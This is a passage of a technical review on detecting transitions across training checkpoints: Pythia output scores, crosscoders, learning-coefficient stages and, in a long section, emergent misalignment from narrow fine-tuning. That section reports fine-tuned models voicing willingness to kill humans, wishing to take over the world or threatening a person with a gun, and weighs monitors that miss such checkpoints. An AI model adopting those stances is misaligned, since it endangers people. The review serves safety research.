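A one-layer version of the model would be easier to check because its degree is 5, and even for x⁵ about 7 million samples are enough for 1% accuracy. For the two-layer model, one could repeat the sampled comparison with ten times as many inputs and see whether the matrix changes. This test could confirm sampling error but not rule it out, because two samples can agree when both have missed the same rare inputs. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the language model is weaker evidence for tensor similarity than the street-number classifier, whose single layer avoids the problems of depth.

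### A sliding window over Pythia

Arnold and colleagues looked for transitions in Pythia, which uses standard attention, by comparing the text that its checkpoints generate. Their method groups the L checkpoints before a candidate boundary and the L after it. It then averages the probabilities that the checkpoints in each group assign to each possible text x, which gives two distributions, P_left and P_right.

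Now suppose someone draws a text from one side, chosen by a coin flip, and an ideal judge who knows both distributions has to work out which side it came from. The judge gives the left side the probability

P(left | x) = P_left(x) / (P_left(x) + P_right(x))

The linear dissimilarity is 2p − 1, where p is the average probability that the judge gives to the correct side. It is 0 if the two sides write identical text and 1 if they never write the same thing. Some algebra turns it into

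D = ½ Σ (P_left(x) − P_right(x))² / (P_left(x) + P_right(x))

with the sum taken over all texts. For example, if there are only two possible texts, and the left side writes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 while the right side writes them with 0.2 and 0.8, then D is 0.36.

Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so the researchers estimated D by sampling. For each prompt, they generated 1,536 ten-token continuations from every checkpoint, then calculated how likely nearby checkpoints were to produce the same continuations. They chose this score over total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a compromise between sensitivity and numerical stability.

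Saving more checkpoints makes it easier to tell a jump from drift, because the formula squares the difference. Arnold and colleagues show that with L = 1 and closely spaced checkpoints, D is proportional to the square of the spacing. If the model is drifting smoothly, halving the interval between checkpoints divides D by about four. But if a jump happens entirely within one interval, its D does not shrink, however close together the checkpoints are.

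### Peaks in Pythia's outputs and weights

The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart. The researchers used 20 excerpts from web text as prompts, and seven very short ones such as "I", "?" and an empty string. They also applied the same score to the weights by sorting each layer's attention weights into a 10,000-bin histogram and comparing the histograms on either side of the boundary.

The weights, like the outputs, changed most at the very start of training. The later peaks matched only in part:

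| Approximate step | Weight histograms (L = 6) | Outputs on short prompts (L = 1) | Average outputs (L = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | peak in layer 5 | single odd checkpoint | no peak reported |
| 40,000 | peak in layer 3 | single odd checkpoint | no peak reported |
| 50,000 | peak in layer 4 | no peak reported | no peak reported |
| 80,000 | peak in layer 4 | single odd checkpoint | peak |

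The odd checkpoints are the brief outliers described in the first section, so they don't mark a boundary between phases. Arnold and colleagues leave open whether these outliers are connected to the changes in the weights.

A wider window suppresses such outliers. Suppose one checkpoint generates completely different text from all the others. With L = 1, the score next to it is 1. With L = 6, the odd checkpoint makes up a sixth of its group and the score falls to 0.09, whereas a complete and lasting change would still score 1. A lone outlier also produces a low plateau for the twelve positions it stays inside the window, while a lasting change produces a peak that falls away on both sides. The peak near step 80,000 is therefore the best candidate for a lasting change, and it roughly coincides with the change in layer 4. One coincidence in a single run isn't strong evidence that the weights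 caused the change in the text.

Weight histograms are also an odd way to compare networks. They avoid the problem of reordered neurons because moving weights around doesn't change the histogram. But this also means that a trained network has the same histogram as one with its weights shuffled at random, which would produce gibberish. A peak in the histogram shows that the sizes of the weights changed, though this may have had no effect on the network's function.

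Where the peaks appeared depended on the prompt. The short prompts were more sensitive than the web excerpts, possibly because a long excerpt restricts what can plausibly come next more than a short or empty prompt does. Some peaks appeared only for certain prompts, which Arnold and colleagues interpret as different behaviours developing at different times. They suggest automatically monitoring many prompts on different topics. This would cover more behaviours than a single average, but it would also produce more peaks by chance, so it would need a threshold based on several training runs.

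### Activations and grammar

The six-checkpoint window can't detect phase changes at the start of training because it needs six checkpoints before the boundary. The earliest boundary it can test is after about step 5,000, and by then Pythia has already learned a great deal of grammar.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured this on three open models with about a billion parameters each. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject, and counted how often the model preferred the correct verb. The pairs came from BLiMP, an English grammar benchmark, and from a multilingual version of it. For each model, they also calculated the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints, averaged over the test sentences. They then looked for places where the accuracy curve or the resulting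 heatmap changed, and chose four checkpoints per model:

| Model | Training tokens at the chosen checkpoints | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between the first and third, with a smaller change at the second |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | accuracy first rose at 2 billion and mostly levelled off after 33 billion |
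| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | accuracy jumped at 6 billion and levelled off after 55 billion |

Pythia trained on about 2 million tokens per step, so its four checkpoints are at roughly steps 64, 500, 2,000 and 143,000. The rise in accuracy was over by about step 2,000, long before any of the later peaks in Pythia's outputs. It also overlaps with the shift that Song and colleagues found in the deep layers of Pythia-1.4B between steps 256 and 512. Accuracy, activation cosines and the geometry of the activations all point to a major change within the first 2% of training. These results come from different model sizes and don't establish the exact timing, but they are more consistent with each other than the evidence for any of the later peaks.

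The activations kept changing after accuracy levelled off, through 3 trillion tokens in OLMo and 341 billion in BLOOM. The cosine similarity between activations can't show whether these later changes mattered because, unlike CKA, it falls when the whole representation rotates, even if the next layer rotates with it and the output stays the same. The researchers also chose the checkpoints by eye, with no threshold or control. This was enough for their purpose of deciding where to look more closely, but the heatmaps alone don't establish a phase change.

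### Crosscoders

To find out what had changed, Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for several networks at once. It takes the activations of all the chosen checkpoints on the same token, describes them with a single list of features, and reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from that list:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Here x_c is the activation vector of checkpoint c, f is the shared list of features, and E_c and D_c are the checkpoint's encoding and decoding matrices. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Because each checkpoint has its own decoding matrix, feature 3,852 can point in one direction at 1 billion tokens and another at 286 billion and still count as the same feature. A rotation of the activations can therefore leave the features unchanged, whereas training a separate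 autoencoder for each checkpoint would make the rotation look like a set of new features.

The crosscoders had 16,384 features, and most covered three checkpoints. Replacing a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually raised its loss by less than 0.2, even at early checkpoints. The increase reached about 0.35 when the checkpoints were very far apart in training.

A feature can be present without being useful, so the researchers estimated how much each one contributed to correct agreement. They approximated how far the model's preference would shift from the correct verb to the wrong one if they set the feature to zero. Then they divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints. A feature with effects of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at three checkpoints would score 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

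In Pythia, many of the features that mattered after 1 billion tokens of training responded to specific pieces of words, such as the "-ans" in "vans". By 286 billion tokens, more of the important features represented grammatical classes, such as prepositions or nouns formed from verbs. Most of the features with large effects mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which is consistent with the two checkpoints being equally accurate. But many mattered at only one of them, so the model kept replacing some of the features it used after its accuracy on the task had stopped improving.

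A few features also seemed to disappear and then return. One, which responds to "man" as a word or part of a word, scored 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion. Features with this pattern were generally harder to interpret, and many responded to punctuation or seemingly random tokens, so I would not conclude much from them unless the result was repeated on another seed.

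The score ignores the sign of each effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks evenly shared. The researchers interpreted the features by hand, and they caution that gradient-based estimates of an effect don't guarantee that it is causal. Three checkpoints are also too few to show how fast a feature appeared. Still, a crosscoder gives candidate answers to the question that can't be answered from the blocks in the bilinear model, and the method doesn't require a standard network.

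### Weight cosines in a model that learns grammar wrongly

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) used a simpler measure, the cosine similarity between each layer's attention weight matrices at consecutive checkpoints. They trained a 12-layer OPT model on 100 million words and found similarities between 0.94 and 1. The values were very close to 1 before step 10,000, then fell and varied more between layers, and finally rose again. Manna and colleagues interpret this as small early updates, followed by specialisation of the layers and then convergence.

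The curve is hard to interpret because the checkpoints were closer together early in training, which by itself raises the early cosines. The last two checkpoints were also at most 800 steps apart, which could explain part of the final rise. The learning-rate schedule further complicates the interpretation. The listed warmup lasts 32,000 steps, but the run ended at step 30,800. If the listing is correct, the learning rate at step 1,000 was only about 3% of its intended peak, so the weights could hardly have moved much.

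The model's grammar changed a good deal while the cosines were near 1. Manna and colleagues tested it on all 67 categories of BLiMP, comparing its average perplexity on the correct and incorrect sentences. It favoured the correct sentences both early and late in training in 34 categories, and only late in training in 9. In the other 24, it favoured the incorrect sentences at both points. The researchers place the formative period at around steps 5,000 to 7,000. The norms of the attention matrices began to differ between layers at about the same time, but the successive cosines showed little sign of this.

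Those dates are uncertain. One of their two methods averages the gap between correct and incorrect sentences before and after each checkpoint, then picks the checkpoint where the two averages differ most. Near either end of the series, one average rests on only a few checkpoints, so noise alone can produce a large difference. For one category, this method put the change at step 30,000 and the other put it at step 8,200. For the 9 late categories, the average dates were steps 20,367 and 6,994, respectively.

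Manna and colleagues propose that the persistent errors arise because the model at first behaves roughly like a table of word-pair frequencies. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is correct and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large corpus of American English. A model that relies on word pairs will assign the wrong sentence a higher probability, and it may then be slow to correct the error. They judged qualitatively that this explanation fits 12 of the 14 persistently wrong categories that provide a fair test, but they had not yet built a word-pair model to check it.

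### A transition in BLOOM that CKA did not show

Holmström and colleagues' neighbourhood measure jumped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model. Another of their measures also jumped, but CKA did not. CKA was already high in the middle layers at the earliest checkpoints, and it was also high in the 560-million-parameter version, which never went through the transition. These scores compare languages, not checkpoints, but they suggest that CKA can miss a later change when it is already high.

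The other measure that jumped also has problems. It keeps only the directions that explain 98% of the variance in the activations, fits a distribution to each language's tokens, and computes the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. This share rose from 0.13 to 0.79. In the finished models with high scores, only two directions were kept, and a probe using only those two identified the language no better than chance. A probe on the discarded directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. Holmström and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't measure sharing between languages. The jump probably marks a real change in the geometry of the activations, in which a couple of directions came to dominate and information about the language ended up in the others.

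The paper's main text describes the two measures as jumping together, but the appendix describes the neighbourhood measure as rising more gradually. An abrupt increase in sharing is therefore less certain than an abrupt change in geometry.

The crosscoder results cover about the same period. If both groups used the same published checkpoints, as the round numbers suggest, steps 10,000 and 100,000 correspond to about 6 billion and 55 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important agreement features in each language. Between those two checkpoints, the overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly. It had clearly risen only at 341 billion tokens, although accuracy had hardly changed since 55 billion. So the model's agreement features apparently did not become more shared across languages during the transition. The comparison covers one layer and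 one type of task, so sharing may have increased elsewhere in the model.

### Stages in the shape of the loss

Another way to divide up a training run is to use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes each checkpoint separately by how the loss behaves when the weights change slightly. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function.

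Take all the weight settings near a checkpoint whose loss is at most ε higher than the checkpoint's own. As ε gets smaller, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. A low λ means that the region shrinks slowly, because the weights can move a long way in some directions with almost no effect on the loss. Such a loss surface is called degenerate. Three losses with two weights, a and b, show how this works (in the last two, b can vary only within a fixed range):

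| Loss | Volume with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | πε | 1 |
| a² | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| a⁴ | proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the first case both weights matter, and λ is half the number of weights, as in any ordinary bowl-shaped minimum. In the second and third cases b has no effect, and in the third the loss is also very flat in a. Researchers therefore often describe the LLC as an effective count of parameters, and it tends to rise as a network learns more complicated structure. For a real network, they estimate it by moving the weights randomly near the checkpoint and measuring the average rise in loss.

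In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a two-layer attention-only language model with standard softmax attention. They divided its training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off or changed direction, at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 of 50,000. The model first learned word pairs, then longer n-grams, and then formed attention heads that mark each token with the previous one, followed by induction heads. In the third stage, when the previous-token heads formed, the LLC fell while the loss also continued to fall, so the two curves provide different information.

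This order fits the word-pair account of early grammatical errors, and it makes n-grams and induction heads reasonable candidate explanations for the changes in the bilinear model. The step numbers don't carry over because the two models differ in their attention, optimiser and length of training.

Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries where the LLC is momentarily steady, and much of the change happens between boundaries. Checkpoints form a bright block in a similarity matrix when little is changing. If the two methods respond to the same events, an LLC boundary should therefore fall inside a block, and the edge between two blocks should fall in the middle of an LLC stage, so the stages and blocks should not line up one for one.

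Estimating the LLC for each of the 101 bilinear checkpoints would help test whether the blocks are a product of the layerwise approximation. The LLC depends on the loss on real text, whereas tensor similarity mostly reflects inputs that don't resemble text. The blocks would be much harder to dismiss if their edges fell where the LLC was changing fastest and the test with repeated random sequences showed induction heads forming at one of those edges.

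## Fine-tuning that makes a language model misaligned

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The checkpoints all start from the same weights, which makes their weights easier to compare, and the new data is an obvious possible cause of any change.

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on examples that are harmful in one narrow way starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to kill humans and a wish to take over the world, as Schreiber and Goldstein recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Training on secure code did not have this effect. In their own experiments, Schreiber and Goldstein asked a model to complete a sentence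 about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. It said it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but track the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. By this test, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance, the figure was 6%.

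The effect also varies with the model and the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Training on reckless medical advice, which is much closer to the test questions, made all 12 misaligned.

### What a rank-1 adapter changes

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it, the adapter:

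output = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is usually small, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, which has 25 million weights, a rank-1 adapter has only 10,000.

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the addition is

α(a · x)b

For each input x, the adapter computes the number a · x, multiplies the fixed vector b by it, and adds the result to the layer's output. The vector a therefore determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and the cosine between two checkpoints' b vectors shows how much the direction of the adapter's effect has changed. The cosine between the complete updates is cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(b₁, b₂), so it falls to 0.5 if both vectors turn by 45°.

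At higher ranks, B and A are harder to interpret separately. Only their product affects the model, as with the query and key matrices in attention, so both can change direction while the model stays the same. Comparing the product BA across checkpoints avoids this problem.

Early rotations need careful interpretation even at rank 1. B starts at zero, so b has no direction at first, and small updates can turn it sharply while it is short. A sideways movement of 0.1 turns a vector of length 0.1 by 45°, but a vector of length 1 by only about 6°.

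### The rotation that Turner and colleagues found

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built small, controlled examples of the effect. They released datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and used rank-1 adapters to study when misalignment appears.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how the 2025 study compared checkpoints. If v(t) is one of the adapter's vectors at step t, the local cosine is

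c(t) = cos(v(t − 5) − v(t), v(t + 5) − v(t))

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and c is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1, so a sudden turn appears as a spike in c.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues found that adapters learn the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. They saw this transition in several model families and sizes, both in the adapter's weights and in misaligned behaviour. This is good evidence that weights and behaviour can change together, but it doesn't establish that a spike in the local cosine generally means a change in behaviour.

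One reason for doubt is that the local cosine c measures bends in the vector's path, not rotations of the vector itself. A vector that moves in a straight line from (1, 0) to (1, 1) rotates by 45°, but c stays at −1 throughout.

Noise can also produce a spike. Suppose each five-step movement is the sum of a steady part s, which is the same every time, and a random part n. In a space with many dimensions, the random parts are nearly at right angles to each other and to s, so

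c ≈ −‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

If the steady part is three times as long as the random part, c is −0.9. If the steady part shrinks to a third of the random part's length, c rises to −0.1, although the average direction of movement hasn't changed. A spike in c could therefore mean that the steady movement briefly slowed.

### Did *An Emergent Mirage* fail to replicate it?

Rao and colleagues conclude that no reproducible transition in the adapter consistently predicted the onset of misalignment. Their experiment overlaps only partly with the earlier one:

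| | Original experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | several families and sizes | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Adapter | rank 1 | rank 1, and separately rank 32 on all target modules |
| Data | narrowly harmful datasets | 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer |
| Training | from aligned to misaligned | three phases: risky, safe, risky (or the reverse) |
| Weight measure | local cosine over five steps either way | the same, leaving out very small movements |
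| Reported result | weights and behaviour change in a narrow window | one early spike, then many peaks and troughs |

The first risky phase with a rank-1 adapter is the closest to a replication, and it did produce a spike in the local cosine at about step 200. Rao and colleagues report that the spike did not correlate with misalignment, but the misalignment scores they cite for this comparison come from a different training run, the one with the rank-32 adapter. A fair test of timing has to use the weights and answers from the same run.

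They also scored the rank-1 run, and describe its misalignment rate as jumping as soon as training on risky advice began. If the jump came well before step 200, that would be evidence against the rotation having caused it. The scores are too far apart to be sure, however. They saved checkpoints every 5 steps but scored behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint, which taken literally means every 125 steps.

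The gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights, also spiked at step 200 in the rank-32 run, though Rao and colleagues call this spike spurious. Unusual behavior at the same step in two different adapters suggests a common cause. The cause could be a real transition or, if both runs used the same data order, an odd batch of examples. Retraining with the examples in a different order would help to distinguish these explanations.

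The later phases are a different test, because the adapter is already trained and the model is moving between two learned behaviours. In the second phase, the model became aligned again within 5 steps, or 40 examples. The local cosine needs a checkpoint from 5 steps earlier, so a score computed within that phase alone would start too late to capture the change. In the third phase, the original data did not make the model misaligned again, so the lack of a clear spike may be correct.

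The safe answers used to realign the model were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to about the same length, the rapid, lasting realignment largely disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again. Response length is a serious confound for any claim about how easily safe data repairs a model, but it doesn't explain why the first round of risky advice caused misalignment.

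Other work also suggests that emergent misalignment depends on the form of the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training examples but kept their content, for instance by turning medical advice into code that returns the same advice. The misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average.

*An Emergent Mirage* is therefore best read as a partial replication in one model, followed by a new test. Its results are a good reason not to use the local cosine as a general alarm, because the score kept rising and falling whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They are weak evidence against the specific transition that Turner and colleagues reported.

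### How sudden is the change in behaviour?

Studies that score many checkpoints disagree about whether misalignment arrives suddenly, partly because they plot it against different things.

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA and scored it every two steps. On flawed medical data, its score for "evil" answers began to rise at steps 14 to 16. By step 20 it had reached 31 out of 100 with mildly harmful data and 47 with strongly harmful data. Runs on clean data stayed near zero. The abstract describes misalignment as evolving gradually, but a rise this large within a few steps is fast for a run of several hundred. Fabricated facts appeared from step 2, so "misalignment" may cover several changes with different timing.

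In Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference between insecure-code and secure-code training stayed near zero until step 8 of about 40 and then grew sharply. By then the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task. Step numbers aren't comparable across these studies because Schreiber and Goldstein used 128 examples per step, while Rao and colleagues apparently used 8. Schreiber and Goldstein's model had seen 1,024 examples by step 8, which Rao and colleagues would have needed 128 steps to cover.

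*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) plots misalignment against training loss instead of time. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuation. Despite this smooth relationship, misalignment could still change suddenly over time, because the loss can fall very quickly. In some runs, the loss dropped early and then levelled off.

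### Movement without misalignment

Several experiments show that finding a rotation in a model's weights doesn't establish that the model behaves in a misaligned way, or vice versa.

The clearest comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They then tried to identify the dangerous checkpoints without looking at the answers:

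| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size of the adapter's update | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Size of the update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Activations along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The seven directions correspond to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. The researchers calibrated the monitor on runs with known misalignment rates. The test shows that the size of the weight change reveals little by itself. It didn't use the direction of the change, so a rotation-based monitor might still work well.

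Nghiem and colleagues also ran the control needed for a weight-based detector, training each model separately on dangerous advice about extreme sports and on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless training moved the activations along the seven directions 72% as far as the dangerous training did for Llama, and 65% as far for Qwen. Yet at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training.

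A "misalignment direction" found in one model doesn't always apply to another. Li and colleagues found that these directions in the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 between models trained on medical advice and on financial advice, but −0.04 between models trained on medical advice and on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment.

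Steering a model away from its misalignment direction during training can make it more misaligned. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) did this while fine-tuning all of a model's weights on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%, in three seeds, while steering along random directions caused no increase. Movement towards or away from a known direction is therefore not a reliable substitute for testing behaviour.

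### What comparing outputs would add

The most direct way to check whether a rotation changed the model's behavior is to give the same prompts to the checkpoints just before and after it. If the answers hardly differ, the rotation had little effect on those prompts. This can easily happen with a rank-1 adapter, because b can turn completely while barely changing the output on any input where a · x is close to zero.

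However, comparing the answers in general isn't enough to show misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Arnold and Lörch in which changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour during this kind of fine-tuning, and alignment degraded last. Truong adds that the behavioural transition in that study came well after the gradient norm peaked. A large jump in output distance could therefore come from a change in style, some time before the model becomes misaligned.

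The sliding-window score that Arnold and colleagues used on Pythia is 1 if fine-tuning changes the format so much that every answer can be traced to the checkpoint that produced it, whether or not any answer is harmful. Applying the same formula to the judge's labels alone isolates alignment but gives a much smaller signal: a rise in the misalignment rate from 2% to 20% scores only 0.08. The score for the labels can never exceed the score for the full answers, because sorting answers into categories can only discard information.

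Researchers should therefore report both scores and simple properties such as answer length. They also need enough answers per checkpoint. With the 400 that Rao and colleagues used, a rise from 5% to 15% is nearly five standard errors, but a rise from 5% to 8% is less than two. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 400 answers come from only eight questions.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate also depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, and may reflect a loss of capability rather than a change in behaviour. One remedy is to choose a set of harmful and harmless answers in advance and calculate the probability each checkpoint assigns to them. This avoids sampling error and the cutoff at 30, so it can show whether a jump in the misalignment rate hides a steady trend. The harmful and harmless answers should be similar in length,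 since longer texts generally have lower probabilities.

One could also test whether the rotation itself matters by scaling the earlier adapter until its update is as large as the later one's. If the two then give equally misaligned answers, the adapter's growth is enough to explain the change in behaviour. If only the later adapter gives misaligned answers, its new direction matters. Repeating the comparison on an adapter trained with safe answers would then show whether the rotation is specific to harmful data.

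## Whether similar checkpoints train alike afterwards

A similarity score compares two checkpoints as they are now. Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still train differently from then on, so a high score doesn't show that both checkpoints will respond to fine-tuning in the same way. It also doesn't show that a model that has forgotten something needs as much training to relearn it as a model that never learned it.

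### Why equal functions can train differently

Two checkpoints that compute the same function can train differently afterwards. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, outputs b × a × x. It computes x both when a = b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1, so any measure of functional similarity, including tensor similarity, gives these two versions a perfect score. Both versions are then trained to output 2x, using half the mean squared error as the loss, a learning rate of 0.01 and inputs whose average square is 1. After one step, the first computes 1.02x, while the second computes 2.0002x and has almost finished learning. They differ because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight.

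Transformers have the same property. Multiplying an attention head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c never changes the outputs, but it divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*). The imbalance may be mild in practice. In the eight public models Kim examined, factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance the paired weights.

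Similar checkpoints can also train differently because of the optimiser. Adam, a standard training algorithm, sets each update using running averages of past gradients and their squares. If these averages differ, two checkpoints with identical weights can take different next steps, and comparing only their weights would not reveal this. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that disturbing these averages changed later updates about as much as disturbing the weights did.

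Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that models with nearly the same outputs can learn at different speeds when trained further. They trained one language model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two nearly matched. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. The bilingual model's advantage must therefore come from something left over from its earlier training. However, the outputs were matched on English and Korean text, so they may still have differed on other inputs.

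### Small changes early in training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how much a small difference between two checkpoints affects later training. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and changed the copy's weights slightly, either in a random direction or along the gradient from one batch of data. They then trained both networks to the end on the same batches in the same order, with deterministic arithmetic, so only the small change could cause the final networks to differ.

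They compared the finished networks using four distances: the Euclidean distance between the weights, the loss barrier, the loss barrier after neuron matching, and the angle whose cosine is the CKA of the last block's activations.

In a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, moving the starting weights by 0.01% of their length led to a large loss barrier between the networks trained from the original and the moved weights. Changing a single weight was enough to produce such a barrier. After a 0.01% move perpendicular to the weight vector, the cosine between the old and new weights is 0.999999995, so a similarity matrix would show the two copies as identical. The same change had much less effect when made at roughly step 125 of 25,000 (0.5% of training). Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% of the weights' initial length produced any barrier.

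Matching the neurons did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies differed in more than the order of their neurons, although a better matching method might have found a lower barrier. None of the four distances compares outputs, although Kwok and colleagues present them all as measures of functional similarity. Averaging the two networks' outputs gives better evidence that their functions differed. The less alike their activations were, the more accurate the average was, and averaging identical predictions can't improve accuracy.

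### Sensitivity later in training

Sensitivity doesn't always keep falling. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, from checkpoints at steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million of its pretraining, the last checkpoint was the most sensitive on two of the five tasks. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo-1B's checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion before instruction tuning, but up to 3% worse afterwards. These two checkpoints don't compute the same function, but the example shows that further training can reverse which checkpoint is better.

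Liu and colleagues found sensitive periods in the middle of pretraining. They changed the weights of a 77-million-parameter model by one part in 100,000 and continued training for 1,000 steps. When they made the change at step 2,000, the changed and unchanged copies had different top predictions for about 27% of tokens afterwards, although their average loss was almost the same. When they made it at step 4,000, the top predictions differed for 1% to 1.5% of tokens.

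Much of this contrast probably comes from the learning rate, which was falling by then. Across ten checkpoints, how far the copies' updates diverged had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate and 0.64 with the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues propose. The learning rate can't explain the early drop that Kwok and colleagues found, because it was still rising at that point in their runs.

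### Measuring how a checkpoint responds

Kwok and colleagues removed all other randomness, so their experiment can't show whether the effect of a change would stand out against the ordinary randomness of training. Truong (2026) measured this directly in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. The paper defines two checkpoints as being in the same training state to the extent that they respond alike to a given intervention after a given number of steps.

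Truong trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible sums. Training with ten random seeds at each of two weight decay settings gave 20 runs. Truong used a rule based on weight norm and training loss to pick 114 checkpoints from these runs, all from before test accuracy first reached 95%.

The intervention was to triple the weight decay for 200 steps and then restore it. Truong continued each checkpoint three times with this pulse and three times without it. The two continuations in a pair used the same batches, while different pairs used different ones. The response is

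response = log₁₀(test loss with the pulse) − log₁₀(test loss without it)

measured 500 steps after the checkpoint. If responses differ between checkpoints much more than between repeats from the same checkpoint, they are a reproducible property of the checkpoint. Truong's measure of this is

reproducibility = variance between checkpoints / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats)

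which came to 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0094), or 0.934, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.97. In terms of test loss, one standard deviation between checkpoints is a factor of 2.3, while one between repeats is a factor of only 1.25. Reproducibility fell to 0.59 at 1,000 steps and 0.53 at 2,000, because the differences between repeats grew faster than those between checkpoints.

### Predicting the response from inside the network

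Truong then tested whether measurements of a checkpoint could replace the experiment, computing fifteen descriptors of each checkpoint that covered the spectra of its weight matrices, its activations and predictions, and its gradients. Weight norm, training loss and test loss predicted most of the variation in most descriptors, so Truong focused on the variation they left unexplained.

After subtracting each seed's average, Truong used this remainder to predict which checkpoints would respond more or less than usual for their seed. On seeds left out of the fitting, the predictions had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.46 with the actual responses. That is clearly better than chance, but it explains only about 11% to 21% of the variance.

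In the harder test, a scoring rule matched each checkpoint with the one expected to respond most similarly from a run with a different seed and the other weight decay. One version of the rule used only weight norm and the two losses, and the other also used distances between the descriptors. Adding these distances reduced the average gap between the matched checkpoints' responses by 16.1%.

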